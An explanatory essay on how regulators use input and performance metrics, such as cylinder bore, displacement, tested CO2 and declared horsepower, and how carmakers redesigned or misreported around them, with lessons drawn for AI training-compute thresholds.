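# Input and performance metrics in vehicle and emissions regulation, and their lessons for AI compute thresholds

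## What regulators can measure, and why they use stand-ins for harm

Governments regulate cars, power stations and other sources of pollution using metrics, which are measured quantities that determine how much tax an owner pays or whether a manufacturer may sell a product. Common metrics include the volume of a car's cylinders, the grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) the car emits per kilometre in a laboratory test, and the tonnes of sulphur dioxide a chimney emits. Most of these rules are meant to limit harms such as lung disease or a warmer climate, but regulators seldom measure those harms directly, so they use the metrics as stand-ins. Decades of motor taxation and emissions law show what happens to such stand-ins once money depends on them.

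The record now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI). Several AI laws place duties on developers according to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers keep getting more capability from each operation, so a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability over time.

### The chain from input to harm

Engineers decide a petrol car's displacement, the volume that all its pistons sweep as they move, long before anyone drives the car. Displacement equals the cross-sectional area of one cylinder times the distance the piston travels times the number of cylinders. An engine with four cylinders, each 8 centimetres across with 8 centimetres of piston travel, has a displacement of about 1,600 cubic centimetres. Displacement is an input metric because it measures what goes into the product. It gives a rough idea of how much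 air and fuel the engine can take in, and therefore of its power and fuel consumption.

The next stage is design, meaning the equipment the maker fits. A law that requires a catalytic converter is a design standard, because it prescribes the hardware. Then a laboratory runs the car on rollers through a test cycle (a fixed pattern of speeds and stops) and records the grams of pollutant per kilometre. That figure is a performance metric, a measure of what the product does. A rule that caps it is a performance standard, which prescribes a result and lets the firm choose the method. The stage after the sale is performance in use, meaning what the car emits when its owner drives it on ordinary roads, including when it is old, say twelve years. The last stage is harm, much of which depends on factors other than the car itself.

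Distance driven is the most obvious of these. Two cars that both emit 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre count the same under a per-kilometre standard. But if one is scrapped after 100,000 kilometres and the other after 250,000, the first has emitted 15 tonnes and the second 37.5. Harm is harder still to measure for pollutants that hurt people nearby. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) points out that the damage from sulphur dioxide depends on the weather and on how close people live to the source, yet regulations count only the quantity emitted.

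### Four demands that conflict

A regulator who has to choose a point on this chain wants four things from a metric:

- a close link to harm;
- measurement that is cheap, and that an outsider can verify;
- a value that exists before the product is in use, since refusing to approve a model is easier than recalling a million cars;
- resistance to gaming, where gaming means improving the number without reducing the harm.

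People working on different problems have listed similar requirements for a good metric. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) cites a report on self-driving vehicles that called for measures to be "valid, feasible, reliable, and non-manipulatable", and warns that the properties people want from metrics conflict with one another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that a metric used in AI rules should rise with a developer's spending, so that the burden falls on firms able to bear it.

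No stage of the chain meets all four demands.

| Stage | What a regulator can read off a car | When the figure exists | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Displacement | On the drawing board | Everything the engine does with its volume |
| Design | Presence of a catalytic converter | On the drawing board | Whether the converter works, and for how long |
| Tested performance | Grams per kilometre in the laboratory | Before sale, once a car runs | The difference between laboratory and road |
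| Performance in use | Grams per kilometre on the road | After sale | Distance driven, and who breathes the exhaust |
| Harm | Illness, warming | Years later, and never for one car alone | Nothing |

Measures lower in the table are more closely linked to harm, but they become available later and cost more to obtain. Anyone with a gauge can check a cylinder. A test needs a laboratory, though one car can represent a whole model. Emissions in use come from millions of exhaust pipes, and The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* notes that performance is hard to measure when sources are this scattered, because checking compliance may require continuous monitoring.

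How easily a measure can be gamed does not follow the same order. A firm can hardly lie about displacement, which anyone can check with the engine on a bench, but it can easily design around the measure by getting more power from the same volume. A laboratory result is harder to improve without burning less fuel during the test, but it is easier to fake because it depends on how the car behaves during a short routine that the maker knows in advance.

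### How much a stand-in loses

Economists can quantify the first demand, the link to harm. Their ideal is a Pigouvian tax, which charges each product an amount equal to the damage it does. Suppose a real tax, based on some stand-in, is $100 too low for one model of car. Some people will buy the car who would not have bought it at the right price. Both the number of these sales and the average loss on each grow with the error, so the total loss grows with the square of the error. An error of $400 on one model causes as much loss as errors of $100 on each of sixteen similar models.

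Jacobsen and colleagues turned this into a score. Write φ for the true damage done by one unit of a product, φ̄ for the average damage across products, and t for the best tax that depends only on the stand-in. That tax is the line of best fit from an ordinary regression of damage on the stand-in, and the share of the ideal tax's benefit that it achieves is

R² = 1 − Σ(φ − t)² / Σ(φ − φ̄)²

which is the familiar statistic for how much of the variation in one thing another thing explains. The result needs some conditions. The main one is that cars which compete closely with each other should not tend to have similar errors in their tax.

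They applied the score to American cars of the model years 1988 to 1992, comparing each model's rated fuel consumption with the CO2 that cars of that model emitted over their lives. R² came to 0.29. Fuel economy rules that ignore how far cars travel before they are scrapped thus recover only about a quarter to a third of the possible benefit, and this held up when they relaxed their assumptions about demand. Noise in the laboratory test mattered far less. The United States had changed its test procedure, which allowed a comparison of old ratings with new ones, and a policy built on the older, noisier ratings still achieved over 95% of the benefit. A regulator could spend heavily on a more exact test and leave most of the loss where it was. (The 95% applies to random error. Errors that manufacturers steer in their own favour are another matter.)

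An input can also be a better stand-in for harm than a test result. Fullerton and West (2010), in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, matched 1,261 people and their cars from a 1994 spending survey to Californian data on engine size, fuel efficiency and emissions per mile. A tax on petrol alone captured 62% of the gain from an ideal emissions tax. Adding taxes on engine size and on the car's age raised that to 71%. Fuel burned is an input, but it rises with every kilometre driven, whereas a laboratory figure in grams per kilometre doesn't measure distance. A metric's usefulness therefore depends on which links in the chain from input to harm it covers, and the common advice to regulate outputs rather than inputs is too simple.

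Jacobsen and colleagues assume that a tax does not change the damage each product does, and they leave out technical change and new models. R² therefore measures only how well a stand-in tracks harm before anyone has reacted to its use.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes what happens after people react. In the usual version, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England, coined the law for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings the following year, identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to mention it.

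The regularity Goodhart had in mind was a relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. His memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) describes how research at the Bank, published in 1970, found this relation to be stable. The Bank used the finding to argue that interest rates alone could control the amount of money, so it could drop its direct controls on lending. It dropped them in 1971. Banks then competed for large deposits by offering much better rates, to the point where some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Broad money, the Bank's preferred gauge, grew far beyond what the relation predicted, while narrow money stayed predictable. Goodhart saw a similar pattern in other developed countries, where the relation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the central bank's chosen definition of money.

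He calls the law a "jocular footnote", and the case that prompted it is disputed, since critics blamed the episode on lax policy. The blunter version that most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities. Her paper, *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern 1997), drew on a chapter by Keith Hoskin.

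Taken literally, that version of Goodhart's law claims too much. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure ever further becomes useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, particularly at the extremes. When very large gaps are comparatively common, pushing hard on the measure is more likely to harm the goal. For a regulator, the law is therefore a matter of degree, and a metric that becomes less reliable under pressure can still be worth using.

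### Technical change, redesign and misreporting

Metrics in vehicle and pollution law fail in three ways, and only one of them is quite what Goodhart described.

Technical change weakens the link between metric and harm even when nobody intends it. As engineers get more power from each litre of displacement, a tax class that once contained modest cars comes to contain fast ones. Sometimes the metric's definition no longer fits the technology. The displacement formula assumes pistons that move up and down in cylinders, so it gives misleading comparisons for a rotary engine, which has no such pistons.

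In redesign, a firm responds to the rule by changing its product to suit the metric, and it reports the number honestly. France and some other European countries let people ride mopeds of less than 50 cubic centimetres with minimal qualifications, so manufacturers built light motorcycles of about 49.9 cubic centimetres. Goodhart's banks also changed what they sold and falsified nothing. Redesign can also cause harm that the metric does not measure. The law professor Cary Coglianese gives an example in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). American regulators required medicine containers that children could not open, and manufacturers complied with containers that many adults could not open either. Frustrated adults left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning that the rule was meant to prevent. Regulators did not test for both child resistance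 and adult access until years later.

Misreporting means that the reported number is false, or is true only during inspection. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Coglianese argues that the freedom that makes performance standards attractive also gives firms opportunities to misreport, and that these standards' supposed superiority over other kinds of rules is still largely theoretical.

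David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant instead distinguish four mechanisms by which metrics fail, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises: the measure was never identical to the goal, its relation to the goal changes at extreme values, it does not cause the goal, or an adversary games it. These categories suit statistical analysis, but someone who has to repair a rule will find it more useful to know what manufacturers did, because the repairs differ. Technical change calls for a new threshold, redesign calls for a different or broader metric, and misreporting calls for inspectors and penalties.

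It can be hard to tell technical change from redesign in response to a rule. A turbocharger forces extra air into the cylinders, so a small engine can produce as much power as a larger one. Makers might fit one because turbochargers have become cheap and good, because the law taxes displacement, or for both reasons. The distinction depends on whether they would have fitted it without the tax, which nobody can observe directly.

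### Taxes, limits and filters

How good a metric has to be depends on what the law does with it.

Under a smooth tax, any error in the metric causes some loss, but the loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors do little harm. A rough metric that is never badly wrong can therefore work well, while one that is very accurate for most products but wildly wrong for a few may not.

A limit works differently, because a product either passes or fails. A measurement error matters only if it changes that result. Suppose the limit is 130 grams per kilometre. A car that emits 140 but tests at 128 goes on sale when it should have failed, while a car that emits 80 but tests at 60 would have passed anyway, even though its error is larger. An error that changes the result either allows harm from a product that should have failed, or deprives the maker and buyers of one that should have passed.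 A limit also gives the firm no reason to go lower once its product passes.

A filter only selects cases for closer scrutiny. For example, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create. Heim and Koessler cite this rule alongside the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which the agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant has passed a set level and investigates more thoroughly only if it has. They conclude from such cases that cruder metrics should generally trigger lighter and less final duties, and that regulators should impose heavy duties only on the basis of a better measurement.

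A filter's false alarm leads to one unnecessary review, which can itself correct the error, but a miss goes uncorrected because nobody reviews the product. That is a reason to set the threshold low, though a very low one captures many harmless products and overstretches the regulator's staff. The case for tolerating a crude metric also depends on the review taking place. If a legislature attaches expensive duties to crossing the threshold itself, a false alarm costs nearly as much as it would under a limit, and firms have the same reason to stay just below the threshold.

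## Taxing cars by the size of their cylinders

From 1910 to 1947 the annual tax on a new British car depended on how wide its cylinders were and how many it had. France, Germany, Italy and Japan based their taxes on other cylinder measurements. These taxes lasted for decades and differed from country to country, so they show fairly clearly how engineers respond when a government sets an input metric.

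### The RAC formula

The British tax used a rating that the Royal Automobile Club (RAC), the main organisation of British motorists, had devised in 1906:

hp = D²n / 2.5

Here D is the bore, or cylinder diameter, in inches, and n is the number of cylinders. The formula omits the stroke, the distance the piston travels. Hodgson's *The RAC HP (horsepower) Rating* derives the formula from ordinary mechanics, though motorists have often taken the missing stroke as proof that the formula was arbitrary.

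The RAC assumed an average pressure of 90 pounds per square inch on the piston during the power stroke and a piston speed of 1,000 feet a minute. The piston's area is πD²/4, so the force on it is about 70.7D² pounds. In a four-stroke engine only one stroke in four delivers power, so the force acts over 250 feet each minute and does about 17,670D² foot-pounds of work. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, which gives 0.535D² horsepower. The RAC assumed a mechanical efficiency of 75% to account for friction and other losses, which leaves 0.40D² horsepower per cylinder, or D²/2.5.

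The second assumption removes the stroke from the formula. Engineers of the time thought that a piston moving faster than 1,000 feet a minute would wear too quickly, so an engine with a long stroke had to turn more slowly than one with a short stroke.

At first the results were close to the truth. Ford's Model T had four cylinders of 3.75 inches, which gives 22.5 horsepower, and its engine really produced about 20. Anders Clausager, whose history of the tax appeared in the Society of Automotive Historians' *Automotive History Review* (2015), thinks the formula somewhat underrated many other engines even then. The RAC meant it only as a guide for buyers comparing cars in catalogues. (Sir Peter Bennett, a member of Parliament whose companies supplied parts to car makers, later said that it came from handicapping races. The manufacturers' own society had recorded the catalogue purpose in 1924.)

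David Lloyd George, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, adopted the rating for his 1909 Budget, probably because motorists could hardly object to their own club's formula. His scale had broad steps. In 1920 the government replaced it with a charge of £1 per horsepower, counting any fraction above a tenth as a whole horsepower. The rate fell to 15 shillings (£0.75) in 1935 and rose to 25 shillings (£1.25) in 1940.

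The MG TC, a sports car of 1945, shows what the formula rewarded. It had four cylinders with a bore of 66.5 millimetres and a stroke of 90, and so a displacement of 1,250 cubic centimetres (cc). With the bore in millimetres the divisor becomes 1,612.9:

66.5² × 4 / 1,612.9 = 10.97

The owner paid tax on 11 horsepower, or £13.75 a year. An engine of the same displacement with equal bore and stroke would have a bore of about 73.6 millimetres and a rating of 13.4 horsepower, so its owner would have paid tax on 14 horsepower. That came to £17.50 a year, 27% more for an engine that takes in the same volume of air.

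### Long strokes and outdated assumptions

British makers lengthened the stroke. In 1907 the average British engine had a stroke 1.12 times its bore. Clausager gives a ratio of 1.37 for 1911, two years after Lloyd George's Budget, and 1.52 for 1924. These figures are weaker evidence of the tax's effect than they seem, because long strokes were also common in other countries at the start of the 1920s.

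The comparison for the late 1930s is better evidence, since by then foreign makers had gone back to wider cylinders. Thirteen small British engines of 1938 and 1939 had an average stroke-bore ratio of 1.56, against 1.19 for sixteen from the Continent. Brockington (1951), in *What is the Ideal Stroke-Bore Ratio?*, gives a smaller pre-war difference, about 1.44 against 1.27. These averages are not adjusted for fuel prices or roads, and some of the difference arose because German designers wanted short-stroke engines that could run fast for hours on the new motorways.

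Some firms sold the same car with two engines, which settles the matter. Ford gave the British Model A a 2,033 cc engine, rated at 14.9 horsepower, instead of the usual 3,285 cc engine. Between 1935 and 1937 Morris sold nearly identical cars of 10 and 12 horsepower, and the larger engine cost only £5 more. British buyers chose the smaller engine about twice as often, while almost all the exported cars had the larger one.

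Meanwhile, the RAC's assumptions went out of date. Hodgson reports that by the late 1930s designers accepted piston speeds of about 2,750 feet a minute, and mechanical efficiency had reached 80 to 90%. Those two changes triple the power of an engine with a given rating, even without a rise in cylinder pressure. A good engine of the period produced three to four times its rated horsepower, and makers began printing both numbers, as in "16/65" for a car rated at 16 horsepower that produced 65.

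This growing error did damage mainly because it differed between engines. If every engine had tripled its power, the tax would still have ranked cars correctly, and the Chancellor could have adjusted the rate per horsepower. But the original Volkswagen's 985 cc engine was about as large as that of a British "Eight", and its wide cylinders would have put the car in the 13-horsepower class.

The tax also encouraged makers to offer a car for every class. In 1936 Morris sold eight models, from 918 to 3,485 cc, and three of its six-cylinder engines differed only in their bore. In Parliament, Christopher Shawcross compared the system to "a vast framework of innumerable pigeon holes" (Hansard, 1947). Another member, Maurice Edelman, said that one supplier of electrical parts had to make 133 kinds of headlamp and 98 kinds of windscreen wiper for the industry. The variety was partly superficial, though.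 Morris built its eight models around four basic engine designs, and Bennett told Edelman that the supplier's many starters came in only two sizes, with modifications.

British makers were also slow to adopt overhead valves. Placing the valves above the piston instead of beside the cylinder allows higher compression and so more power from the same fuel, but a narrow cylinder leaves little room for them. By 1939 only two of the six big British makers, Morris and Vauxhall, had switched, and Morris still had not done so on its smallest car. Fiat had converted its small engine in 1934. The tax cannot be the whole explanation, because Ford and Plymouth kept side valves into the 1950s in America, which had no comparable tax.

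### Small cars, exports and American competition

There is much stronger evidence that the tax changed the shape of engines than that it changed their size, and historians disagree about whether it created the British small car. Clausager quotes Roy Church, who calls the idea "without foundation", and William Plowden, who thought the tax was basic to the industry's whole strategy by 1920. Germany abolished its annual tax on new cars in 1933 and went on making mostly small ones, because fuel was expensive and incomes were low. Similar pressures existed in Britain, which also taxed petrol. In the late 1930s, the tax on an 8-horsepower car was about £3 a year less than the tax on a 12-horsepower one. That mattered to someone who earned £4 or £5 a week and drove a £50 second-hand car, but it was not the only reason to choose the smaller car.

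From 1934 to 1938 Britain exported 18.5% of the cars it made, against 5.9% for the United States, and its share of the Australian market rose from 28% in 1934 to 41.5% in 1939. The common complaint that the tax ruined exports is therefore too strong for the 1930s. But British makers sold mainly small cars abroad and had little to offer buyers who wanted something larger. Most of their exports went to the Empire, where several countries charged lower duties on British goods. After the war the government badly needed foreign currency, and buyers in the countries that could supply it wanted bigger cars.

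The tax's best-documented side effect is protection against American cars. From 1921 a Model T cost £23 a year in tax and a Morris Cowley £12. The Cowley soon replaced the Ford as Britain's most popular car although it cost more to buy, and Clausager regards the tax as the main reason. But much of the protection must have come from Britain's import duty of one third. When the government lifted the duty for about a year in 1924, imports nearly doubled to almost 50,000 cars, even though the horsepower tax was still in force.

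The horsepower tax cut announced in 1934 offers a test of the tax's own effect. British car imports rose from 3,900 in 1933 to 10,178 in 1934, and Star (Christchurch)'s *Horse Power Tax* (1935) attributes almost all of the increase to American cars. The cut took effect only in January 1935, so buyers must have been anticipating it. The dollar had also lost about a third of its value against the pound since late 1932, which made American cars cheaper regardless of the tax. But Evening Post's *British Cars* (1934) reported that second-hand American cars in Britain had risen in price by as much as 50% since February. A lower annual tax would explain that rise, but a cheaper dollar should have pushed those prices down.

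There is much less evidence that anyone designed the tax to protect British carmakers. The RAC wrote its formula two years before the Model T existed. A 1929 news report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past describes British makers asking the government to keep the import duty but abolish the horsepower tax, because it hurt their exports. After the 1935 cut in the tax, however, they wanted the government to confine the lower rate to British cars.

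### From bore to displacement to a flat rate

By the end of the war nobody defended the formula. Hugh Dalton, the new Chancellor, told Parliament in October 1945 that the cylinder bore "has no friends" (Hansard, 1945), and proposed to charge £1 for every 100 cc of displacement instead. Most manufacturers wanted narrow tax bands, which would disturb their designs less. Others wanted wide bands, which would lead to fewer models and longer production runs. Dalton chose narrow bands.

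The new tax applied to cars first registered from January 1947. It removed the penalty on wide cylinders, so the MG TC and a hypothetical version with the same engine capacity but equal bore and stroke would have paid the same. It still charged more for a larger engine, even though the export drive was supposed to produce larger engines. In June 1947 Dalton conceded that the change had been "only a judicial separation" between design and taxation. He announced that from January 1948 every car registered since the start of 1947 would pay a flat £10 a year, regardless of engine size.

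The flat rate cost the Treasury little at first, because older cars stayed on the horsepower rating and the owners of about half the cars on the road already paid only £10 or £12.50. To recover some revenue from the rich, Dalton doubled the purchase tax on cars with a basic price of £1,000 or more. The following year, Jaguar launched its XK120 at a basic price of £998, just under the threshold.

British engines changed shape slowly, because makers kept using engines they had already paid to develop. Ford's Anglia of 1959 had a bore of 81 millimetres and a stroke of only 48. The RAC formula would have taxed its engine, which was just under one litre, as 17 horsepower. Buyers also chose larger engines. In 1955, 7.5% of new cars sold in Britain had engines above 2,500 cc, compared with 0.5% in Germany and 0.2% in France, where displacement still determined the tax. Part of the old system survived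 for years. Motor Sport's *A taxation anomaly which survived the budget* found in 1965 that certain cars rated below 7 horsepower still qualified for a lower rate, and its writer had once considered lining the cylinders of his Austin Seven to make them narrow enough to qualify.

### French and German formulas

Germany based its tax horsepower on displacement from the start, in 1906. One unit corresponded to about 262 cc in a four-stroke engine. A two-stroke engine fires on every turn of the crankshaft instead of every second turn, so the law multiplied its displacement by 1.5. In 1928 Germany dropped the horsepower units for cars and taxed displacement directly. A displacement tax favours small engines but does not affect the choice between wide and long cylinders.

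France changed its formula more often, and each version left makers different ways to add power without adding tax.

| Rating | What it depended on | What a maker could raise untaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1910 to 1947 | Bore and number of cylinders | Stroke, engine speed, cylinder pressure |
| Germany, from 1906 | Displacement | Engine speed, cylinder pressure |
| France, from 1956 | Displacement, with a lower factor for diesel | Engine speed, cylinder pressure |
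| France, from 1978 | Displacement and gearing, with a lower factor for diesel | Engine speed, cylinder pressure |
| France, from 1998 | Maximum power and tested CO2 | Power only at the cost of more tax |
| France, from 2020 | Maximum power | Power only at the cost of more tax |

The version of 1978 was an attempt to make an input metric follow fuel consumption. The European Court of Justice's *Opinion of Advocate General* (1999) sets it out as

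P = m (0.0458 × C/K)^1.48

where P is the rating in fiscal horsepower (CV), m is 1 for petrol and 0.7 for diesel, and C is the displacement in cc. K is the car's road speed at 1,000 engine revolutions a minute, averaged over its gears. A car with high gearing turns its engine fewer times per kilometre and tends to burn less fuel. Raising K by 10% cut the rating by about 13%, so a maker could lower its customers' tax with a different gearbox.

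The formula also favoured French cars. France had taxed large engines heavily since the war, and by the 1980s cars above 16 CV, all of them imported, paid a special flat tax several times higher than the top rate for other cars. The Court ruled against that tax in 1985. France replaced it with a graduated scale, but in 1987 the Court found that two features of the new system still favoured French cars. The band from 12 to 16 CV, which held the largest French models, covered five ratings, while the other bands covered two or three. The law also capped K at 21 for cars of more than 100 kilowatts. With that cap, any manual car above about 3,110 cc was rated over 16 CV however little fuel it used. The cap looked like an engineering constant, and it took a lawsuit to establish its effect.

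From 1998 France based the rating on a car's CO2 emissions and power instead of its engine dimensions. The formula was C/45 + (P/40)^1.6, where C is CO2 emissions in grams per kilometre and P is power in kilowatts. A car with emissions of 150 grams per kilometre and 80 kilowatts of power scored 3.3 + 3.0, which rounds to 6 CV. Since 2020 the rating has depended on power alone, and France taxes CO2 separately.

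### Turbochargers and the two-litre line

An engine's power depends on its displacement, its speed and the pressure in its cylinders. A tax on displacement leaves speed and pressure untaxed, and a turbocharger raises the pressure.

Italy gave its carmakers a strong reason to fit turbochargers by charging a higher rate of value-added tax on cars above 2,000 cc. This created a notch, a point where one more cubic centimetre raised the tax on the whole car. Ferrari sold Italians a 1,991 cc version of its 2.9-litre 308. At first it had no turbocharger and made 155 horsepower, which was slow for a Ferrari. In 1982 Ferrari added a turbocharger and raised the output to 220 horsepower, slightly more than the fuel-injected 308 of the time. Maserati's Biturbo, launched in 1981, had two turbochargers on a 1,996 cc engine.

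Turbochargers were spreading even in countries with no such line, so their presence on an Italian car is weak evidence of the tax's effect. Ferrari's two engines are better evidence. The firm made the small one mainly for Italy and sold the large one abroad, so the large one comes close to showing what Ferrari would have built without the tax. Such redesigns also make econometric estimates less informative about displacement taxes. Fullerton and West's estimate for a tax on engine size, for example, uses data on American cars, whose makers had no displacement tax to design around.

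The government could also change the threshold. In 1978 Italy raised it to 2,500 cc for diesels, just as an Italian maker was about to launch a diesel slightly below that size. The European Commission called this protectionist. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court* (1986) dismissed the case because most imported diesels had benefited too and large Italian petrol cars were still taxed at the higher rate.

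A year later Jean Mischo, an adviser to the same court, wrote in a footnote that engines with turbochargers or sixteen valves could now produce more power than much larger ones. He expected that most member states would therefore have to revise their car taxes (Mischo, 1987, *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Mischo delivered on 16 June 1987*).

Japan has taxed cars by displacement in steps of 500 cc since 1950, and Japanese carmakers have sold many engines just under a step, at 1,498 and 1,998 cc, some of them turbocharged. The smallest class, which is taxed the least, has a limit of 660 cc, and turbochargers are common there too. By the late 1980s, displacement was such a poor guide to a Japanese car's power that when the carmakers wanted to restrain power, they agreed to cap horsepower.

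## Limiting declared engine power: Japan's 280-horsepower agreement

From about 1989 to 2004, Japanese carmakers kept to an informal agreement not to sell cars in Japan with more than 280 horsepower. Power is a performance metric, so makers could not get around the limit by fitting turbochargers, as they had with displacement taxes. But each maker declared the power of its own engines, and some cars probably produced well over 280 horsepower.

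### How engineers measure power

An engine's power is its torque, or twisting force, multiplied by its speed. To measure it, engineers connect the engine to a dynamometer, a machine that applies a braking load to hold the engine at a chosen speed, and record the torque. With torque T in newton metres and speed N in revolutions a minute, the power in watts is

P = T × 2πN / 60

They repeat this over a range of speeds, and the highest result is the engine's rated power. Torque usually peaks at a lower speed than power does. Nissan's *Fairlady Z 300ZX* lists the sports car's maximum torque as 388 newton metres at 3,600 revolutions a minute, where the formula gives 146 kilowatts. The engine reached its maximum power, 206 kilowatts, at 6,400 revolutions a minute, where torque had fallen to about 307 newton metres.

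Japan uses metric horsepower, or PS, from the German *Pferdestärke*. One PS is 735.5 watts, slightly less than the 745.7 watts of British and American horsepower. Nissan's 206 kilowatts is 280 PS or 276 British and American horsepower, so English-language accounts often give the Japanese limit as 276.

The rating also depends on which parts are attached to the engine during the test. Until the early 1970s, American makers advertised gross power, measured without the alternator, radiator fan and water pump, and sometimes with a freer exhaust than the car would have. They then switched to net power, measured with the normal accessories, air filter, emission controls and exhaust in place. An engine's net rating is lower than its gross rating, so part of the drop in advertised American horsepower in those years came from the change in measurement. Japanese makers made the same switch in the 1980s,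 before they agreed on the 280 PS limit.

Carmakers could still make favourable choices when measuring net power, such as how much oil to put in the engine, which fuel to burn and how to set the engine's computer. In 2005 the American standards body SAE tightened the rules on these choices and introduced a certified rating, which requires an approved outsider to witness the test. Some unchanged engines then received different ratings.

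| Car | Old rating (hp) | New rating (hp) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry 3.0 V6 | 210 | 190 | −9.5% |
| Toyota Camry SE V6 | 225 | 210 | −6.7% |
| Acura RL | 300 | 290 | −3.3% |
| Lexus ES 330 | 225 | 218 | −3.1% |
| Chevrolet Corvette Z06 | 500 | 505 | +1.0% |

Makers did not have to retest existing engines, and Ford left its Five Hundred at 203 horsepower to save the expense. The Acura RL was the American version of the Honda Legend, the car that would end the Japanese agreement. According to a post in the owners' forum thread *SAE new horsepower rating system*, the Legend kept its rating of 300 PS in Japan with an identical engine. Since 300 PS is 296 American horsepower, the difference in units accounts for four of the ten horsepower between the Legend's rating and the RL's, and the test rules account for the other six.

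### How the agreement began

Japanese carmakers were already used to voluntary limits. *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (Japan Times, 2008) traces the practice to the mid-1970s, when gangs speeding around Japanese towns in cars and on motorcycles worried the police. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) suggested that its members mark their speedometers only up to 180 kilometres an hour and fit a device that cut off the fuel at that speed.

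By the late 1980s more than 10,000 people a year were dying on Japanese roads, and carmakers were preparing much faster sports cars even though the top speed limit was 100 kilometres an hour. According to Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained*, JAMA's members agreed to the power cap in 1989 to prevent a horsepower war. The cap had no legal force. The Ministry of Transport approved new models and could press carmakers to comply without a law, but there is little public documentation of what it asked them to do.

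Even the starting date is uncertain. Nissan launched the Fairlady Z in July 1989 with exactly 280 PS, and All Andorra's *Nissan 300 ZX (Z32). Red version with tuning* calls it the first car marketed under the ceiling. A translated newspaper report in the forum thread *Since the gentlemens agreement has expired* dates the cap to 1990. The makers may have taken the figure from the most powerful car already on sale and agreed to the cap afterwards.

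Over the following years, the Nissan Skyline GT-R, Honda NSX, Mazda RX-7, Toyota Supra and the fastest Mitsubishi and Subaru saloons all reached the same declared figure. The makers let some limited editions from their own tuning divisions exceed it. Nissan's division sold a reworked Skyline with 400 PS, and Subaru's sold an Impreza with 296 horsepower.

### Did the cars make more than they declared?

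The ratings were suspiciously uniform. Mitsubishi's saloon had a turbocharged two-litre engine with four cylinders, the NSX had a three-litre V6 without a turbocharger, and the RX-7 had a rotary engine. Such different engines were unlikely to all peak at 280 PS by chance. The makers must have adjusted either the engines or the numbers, but the uniformity alone does not show which. A firm that lowered its turbocharger's pressure to stay at 280 PS would have complied honestly.

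Most of the evidence that carmakers adjusted their declared power figures comes from enthusiasts, who most often cite the Skyline GT-R. Car Throttle puts its true output at 300 horsepower for the R32, the first version sold under the agreement, and over 350 for the R34, the last, "depending on which sources you believe". Garage Dreams' *Why Are Japanese Cars Limited To 276hp?* cites dynamometer tests of the R34 at 330 to 340 horsepower, without saying who ran them or how. The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History* repeats a motoring journalist's figure of about 320.

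Such numbers are imprecise because enthusiasts usually test a whole car on rollers, which measure power at the wheels after the gearbox and axles have absorbed some of it. To compare the result with the maker's rating, the tester has to guess the loss. If a GT-R delivers 280 horsepower at the wheels, its engine makes 311 horsepower assuming a 10% loss and 350 assuming a 20% loss. The difference between these two estimates is 39 horsepower, more than half of the excess that Garage Dreams reports.

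A used GT-R that makes 340 horsepower may have made less when it left the factory, because owners of turbocharged cars can cheaply raise the boost pressure. The makers had built these engines to withstand much more power than they declared, and Engineering Community's *15 Years at 276 HP* even credits the agreement with forcing engineers to over-engineer. A convincing test would remove the engines from several unmodified cars and run them under the Japanese net protocol, but nobody seems to have published one.

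The makers' own ratings abroad are better evidence. All Andorra reports 304 PS at 6,400 revolutions a minute for the twin-turbocharged 300ZX, 9% more than Nissan declared in Japan at the same engine speed. That gap is within the range of the later American re-ratings, so generous American testing could explain it. Car Throttle reports 276 horsepower for the Japanese Mitsubishi GTO and 320 for the American version, the 3000GT VR-4, with no mechanical changes. That 16% difference is well beyond any in the table, so generous testing is less likely to explain it.

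Both versions of the Mitsubishi had the same maximum torque, 308 pound-feet, which is weaker evidence of understated power than Car Throttle suggests. Torque peaks at a lower engine speed than power, so Mitsubishi could have reduced the Japanese engine's output at high engine speeds, perhaps only in its software, without changing the maximum torque. Some makers probably did declare too little power, but the gap between declared and actual power for any particular car, including the GT-R, remains a rough estimate.

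### Why the cap eroded

Carmakers usually have a reason to exaggerate power, and customers may catch them. In *Horse Power Lies???*, drhite (2005), a disappointed Acura owner, complained when the RL's rating fell and recalled that Mazda had offered to buy back RX-8s that had less power than advertised. Under the Japanese cap, carmakers understated power instead. A buyer who paid for 280 horsepower and got 320 had nothing to complain about, a rival that was also under-declaring had little reason to expose anyone, and nobody audited the figures.

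A maker could also make a car faster without breaking the agreement, because the cap covered only peak power. The Fairlady Z made about 199 PS at 3,600 revolutions a minute. Another 10% of torque at that engine speed would have added 20 PS in ordinary driving without changing the declared maximum. Removing 100 of the car's 1,570 kilograms would have improved its power-to-weight ratio as much as adding 19 PS.

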